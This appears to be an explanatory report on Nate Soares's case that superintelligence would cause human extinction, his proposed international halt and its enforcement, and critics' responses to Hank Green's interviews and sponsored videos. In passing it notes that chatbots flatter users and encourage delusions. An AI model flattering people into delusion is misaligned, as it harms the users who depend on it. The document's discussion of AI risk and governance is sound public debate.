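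In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to any such number. When someone with Hubinger's job says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. Soares largely agrees. When Boyd suggested these percentages came out of thin air, Soares said "That's right", because nobody has ever built anything significantly smarter than a human. Hubinger's figure is therefore better evidence of how worried he is than of how likely extinction is. The same ignorance would undermine a confident estimate of 0.1%, and it makes the near certainty of the book's title hard to justify.

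Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of training leading models there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". His resignation recalls a viewer's note on *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder*, which says Soares told laboratory staff who seemed to have "seen a ghost" to quit, though no transcript confirms that paraphrase. The same viewer wondered whether the public would believe a whistleblower.

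Soares gave Hagens similar advice for young people, recommending against working for "the labs that are building the doomsday devices". He thought it more honourable to study what happens inside AIs or measure how dangerous they are. But he said it mostly doesn't matter what the labs do, because if one stops, another will continue. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, said this competition is why alarmed people keep building AI.

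### Stopping everyone at once

Soares therefore wants governments to agree on an international halt. He told Hagens that he had never asked any country to slow down alone. He would like American politicians to start by saying the United States would stop if everyone else did, and by developing ways to detect cheating.

Training a leading model takes specialised chips, which few factories can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Soares thinks this would make a ban easier to monitor than uranium enrichment. Under the treaty he described, governments would track the chips and check that data centres were using them to run existing AIs instead of developing smarter ones. People could keep their chatbots and self-driving cars, and researchers could keep AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and helps with drug discovery.

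Bateman pointed out that countries struggle to agree even about overfishing. A freeze might also leave the United States permanently ahead, China slightly behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares replied that other countries could still catch up in the uses the treaty allowed, and the United States could let them use its chips remotely.

Bateman then asked what would happen if a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea broke the agreement. Soares would rely first on diplomacy and the treaty's mechanisms, and then on sabotage like Stuxnet, the computer virus used against Iran's nuclear programme. As a last resort he would use military force, even against countries with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and he thinks a superintelligence would not. Bateman noted that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran's programme, and that Israel and the United States later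 attacked Iran.

Hagens thought the main obstacle was trust. If he ran an AI company and believed everything Soares had said, he would shut it down only if he was sure that everyone else would do the same, and he could never be sure. Soares accepted this about company heads but not about political leaders, who in his view have not yet understood the danger. He pointed out that nuclear war seemed almost inevitable after two world wars, yet countries avoided it. They also banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

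Those examples show that rival governments can cooperate when they are frightened enough, but the nuclear example is less reassuring about enforcement. India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world survived those failures, but if Soares is right, it would not survive a single failure to prevent superintelligence, so his treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear treaty he takes as a model.

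A ban would probably also get harder to enforce. A human being runs on about a hundred watts, as much as a large light bulb, so Soares expects that AI will not always need enormous data centres. He admits that a ban would be difficult to maintain forever, but he wants it to buy time. The Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) describes his proposal as a ban on research towards superintelligence, which would have to cover the search for more efficient methods. Inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but would have much more trouble finding a few researchers with a better algorithm.

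## How did viewers and critics respond?

One viewer, who hadn't expected to finish the conversation, watched all of it and called it "very interesting" in a note on *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder*. The viewer was struck that AI companies show the public only a finished product and keep back "the things on the cutting room floor". The viewer also agreed with Soares that people who try to control how something grows may get what they wanted along with something unintended.

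That is one person, and probably not a typical one, because most people don't finish long YouTube videos. 80,000 Hours (2025), a career-advice nonprofit that also makes films about AI risk, reported that the average viewer watched 29% of its first long film and 35% of its second. The first film, about a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025, and 97.3% of the people who rated it liked it. Alarming videos about AI can therefore be popular, though some commenters called that film fear-mongering or said language models were only "prediction tools" that could never reach superintelligence. These figures are for other videos, so they don't show how Green's audience responded to Soares.

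### A critic in Savannah

The fullest criticism is a 3 December 2025 essay on fromjason.xyz. Its author describes watching the interview in "utter disbelief". To the author, Green seemed to be "outright gushing" over Soares and to have dropped the critical habits people expect of him.

Yet the essay also describes Green asking awkward questions. It uses the medical saying that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras, to suggest that Green kept looking for ordinary explanations while Soares steered him towards unusual ones. Both descriptions of Green could be accurate, since an interviewer can ask good questions and then let poor answers go. But the essay reproduces no questions or answers from the conversation, so its readers cannot tell which answers Green should have challenged.

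The essay's author would have forgiven the interview as poor preparation on Green's part, but considered a second video, which Green presented on the educational channel SciShow, "wildly irresponsible". Most of the essay's detailed criticism is about the SciShow video.

A day later the same author complained about Green's choice of guests in *Has Hank Green ever platformed a non-white male in tech?* (fromjason.xyz, 2025). They could not find a video in which he had hosted or discussed anyone in technology who was not a white man, though they assumed there were a few. They suggested Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper whose title Rutt had quoted to Soares, among others. This criticism is more useful than the one about gushing, because if Green had also interviewed Gebru, his viewers could have heard the case against Soares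 from someone who helped make it.

### The SciShow video

In *We've Lost Control of AI*, Green speaks directly to the audience and warns of catastrophe. Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the video, and Green recommends its tools for political action at the end. An essay on fromjason.xyz distinguishes this from ordinary sponsorship, in which a company buys a slot in the middle of a video the channel wanted to make anyway. Here, the essay says, "The video itself is the advertisement." It doesn't make that accusation about the conversation with Soares.

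Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, made a video attacking the SciShow episode. He disputed its comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, called one of its alignment examples misleading, and objected that it played down practical problems that are already visible. Control AI had once approached him about working together, and after looking into the group, he came to feel that it was acting as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

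That accusation needs evidence about where Control AI's money comes from, and his critics have not produced much. The Savannah essayist agrees with Brown but admits finding the group's funding opaque. A forum user called corbin welcomed another rebuttal, of AI videos by SciShow and two other popular science channels, but remarked that its maker was "too busy hunting for whoever is paying". Corbin then looked for the funders as well, and concluded that Control AI appeared to have funded at least some of the videos.

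SciShow has also worked with a second campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, which has interviewed Soares on its own podcast. The institute was the partner for SciShow's *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, which had a different presenter. Viewers who trust SciShow to teach them science have good reason to want to know when a campaign group has paid for a video. The payments do not show that the AI industry is behind the campaigns, or that the videos' claims are false.

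The essay's most specific accusations concern the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the essay, Green read it out almost word for word but dropped "extinction". If so, he left out the word that made the statement remarkable. But that omission doesn't fit well with the idea that he was telling his audience a ghost story, since keeping the word would have made the statement more frightening.

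Green also said, correctly, that Nobel Prize winners had signed the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis signed it in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes in 2024, Hinton in physics and Hassabis in chemistry. The essay denies that laureates signed and, relying on Brown, says Green was thinking of a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The mistake may have arisen because neither man had won his prize when he signed.

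The two documents differ in a way that matters to the essayist. The Red Lines text lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights abuses, but never mentions extinction. The 2023 statement doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, how soon, or what governments should do about it, so the head of an AI company can easily sign it and then lobby for whatever rules suit the company. The book Soares came to discuss is much less convenient for AI executives because it explains the danger at length and calls for a particular remedy.

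### The video Green endorsed

The essay's reading list includes a thread titled "We need to talk about that video Hank endorsed" from r/nerdfighters, a Reddit forum for fans of the Green brothers. The thread is probably about a film by somebody else that Green had recently endorsed, not the Soares interview, since people do not usually speak of someone endorsing his own interview.

That film, 80,000 Hours' second, was about Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. Green told his followers to watch it and then "watch it a second time" so that YouTube would show it to everyone. According to 80,000 Hours, he had not promoted anyone else's channel that way for a year. The thread's title probably refers to this film.

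Green's recommendation may have had less effect than his fans or critics would suppose. The film had 2.7 million views by the end of 2025, but its makers saw no clear jump after his post, though many people said they had subscribed because of him. The makers were still delighted, and mentioned the "massive shoutout" when they introduced their third film, about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

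### Is extinction a distraction?

The essayist compares talk of extinction to the ghost stories that Savannah's tour guides tell outside mansions in what was once a busy slave port. The essayist thinks both are thrilling and distract people from something worse and more real. The essay quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said people were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention" from what regulation needs to solve. The neglected harms include AI's damage to the environment and its use against marginalised people. When CNN asked Hinton about such concerns in 2023, he said they "weren't as existentially serious".

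The argument has spread beyond Green's audience. A commenter on Under the Desk News, responding to a different item about Soares, linked to the essay, added the exploitation of workers in poorer countries to the list of harms, and called Soares's movement "doomsayers and shills".

Whether extinction is a distraction depends first on whether it is a real danger, which can't be settled by asking who benefits from the warning. The essay mostly assumes the danger is "science fiction". But if Soares is right, a politician who ignored him to focus on data centres' water use would be the one distracted. If he is wrong, time spent on his warnings is wasted, whatever anyone intended.

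The critics could still defend a narrower claim, that people have limited attention and extinction takes up too much of it. This is more plausible for legislators than for Green. A committee that spends its year on superintelligence has less time to address discrimination by today's software, whereas Green has kept complaining about AI videos, chatbots and recommendation algorithms. The critics are right that Soares ranks these problems below extinction.

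But the two sides also rely on some of the same evidence. Soares's main example is chatbots that encourage delusions, which are already hurting people. Research into why chatbots do this would be useful even to someone who worried only about present harms.

### Who would gain from the rules?

The charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, is more concrete. If governments required a licence to train or release a powerful model, OpenAI and Google could easily pay for the lawyers and safety tests, but a group that gives its model away might not have the income to do so. The licence would then remove a free competitor. fromjason.xyz says that Control AI is lobbying Congress for such licences, and predicts that the exceptions company heads promise for open models will never appear.

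The essay also quotes a report that two nonprofits worried about AI catastrophe each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in three months, with funding from organisations close to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, finances one of those organisations, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype backs another. These are small sums by the standards of Washington lobbying, but wealthy people from the technology business are paying for some of this work.

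The international halt that Soares is asking for, and that he described to Bateman and to his own listeners, would hurt the same companies. It would stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from building the product they are spending most of their money to develop. The essayist ties Soares to the industry by citing the investor Peter Thiel's funding of MIRI and a selfie Yudkowsky once took with Sam Altman, but Soares tells people who work at the laboratories to quit.

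A broader criticism, published six days after the essay, also fits Soares poorly. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objected to technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Soares disagrees on both points, since he thinks governments can prevent superintelligence and that no company knows how to make it safe.

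Soares could still help companies without meaning to. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. If Soares frightens voters into demanding that the government act, legislators might reject his proposed halt as too drastic and instead require the licences that large companies prefer.

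Even the halt could protect today's leading companies to some extent. Under the treaty Soares proposes, companies could keep selling their existing models, and no newcomer could overtake them by training a better one. Bateman raised this problem about countries, but it applies equally to companies. Open developers could catch up if governments let everyone train models up to the level of the best existing one, but not if each developer was held to its current level. Governments would also have to decide whether to allow the release of powerful open models at all, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The people who make open models therefore have reason to oppose Soares's plan, even if he has no interest in helping OpenAI.

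### What Green thought afterwards

Green does not seem to have started campaigning for the book's conclusion. In his next video after the SciShow episode, he said that people he dined with in San Francisco talked constantly about how not to die, because "it's the only bad thing they can still imagine happening to them". The Savannah essayist took this as a sign that Green was coming to his senses about AI, but may have read too much into it, since Green was describing rich people's fear of death in general.

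He was more explicit in February 2026, in a Decoder podcast interview that The Verge published as *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026). He was worried about AI "in a bunch of different ways", mainly because its worst effects kept surprising everyone. People had expected users to fall in love with chatbots, he said, but not that a chatbot would be "so nice to you that you'd go crazy". He concluded that "we're focused on the wrong problems" and that AI would probably do harm in some way nobody had predicted, as social media had.

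Soares would agree about the surprises, but he draws a definite prediction from his ignorance of the details, while Green concludes only that something surprising will happen. Green said he didn't know whether a "digital god" was coming, and offered the "hot take" that people would still be using phones in 500 years. Someone who expected imminent extinction would be unlikely to say that, even as a joke.

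He was more animated about the AI that selects what people see. "We are all controlled by AI all of the time already", he said, meaning the recommendation algorithms on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, which he thinks have shaped people's values for ten years. He predicted that later generations would find it embarrassing that we gave up choosing what to watch and enjoyed it.

An undated, apparently machine-written summary of one of Green's videos attributes a similar ranking to him. *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality* puts superintelligence at the end of a long list that also includes energy costs, stolen work, an economic bubble and the loss of the junior jobs in which people learn a trade. His greatest fear is supposedly that a handful of companies will define reality for billions of people, through chatbots as well as recommendations. This fits what he told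 Decoder, but the wording is not Green's and the video may predate his conversation with Soares, so the summary cannot show that he changed his mind. In the second half of the video, Green's viewers also heard from a sceptic, Cal Newport, who expects smaller, specialised models to replace the giant ones.

In August 2026, Green apologised for relying on ChatGPT and paused his personal channel, which had carried the conversation with Soares. He denied that AI had written his scripts, but Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, quotes him admitting that the "dopamine" he got from language models was unhealthy. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* describes a later video in which he promised never to use AI as a source. He was still "not a pure AI-hater", and the objections to AI that Rogelberg reports from his apology concern how companies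 train their models, their economic power and the climate.
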